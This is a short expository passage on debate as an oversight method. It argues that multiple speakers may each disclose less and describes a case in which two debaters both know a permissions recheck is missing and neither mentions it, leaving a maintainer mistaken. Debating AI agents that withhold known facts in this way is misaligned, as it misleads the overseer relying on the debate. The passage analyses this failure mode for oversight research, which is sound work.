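Even in theory, adding a second speaker can leave the listener worse off. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, this can happen when speakers lose something by disclosing checkable information, because each may disclose less when there are others. For example, two debaters with a hundred words per turn could each leave a minor fault for the other to mention.

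The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study were not told what the judges believed, so people can benefit from debate even when neither speaker has a model of them as individuals. But two such debaters could argue about whether ten minutes of stale permissions is acceptable and never mention the recheck, because both know there isn't one. The maintainer would go on believing there was one unless she brought it up. If both debaters knew about her mistake, the one arguing against the change would have a reason to correct it, even though the other would have a reason not to.
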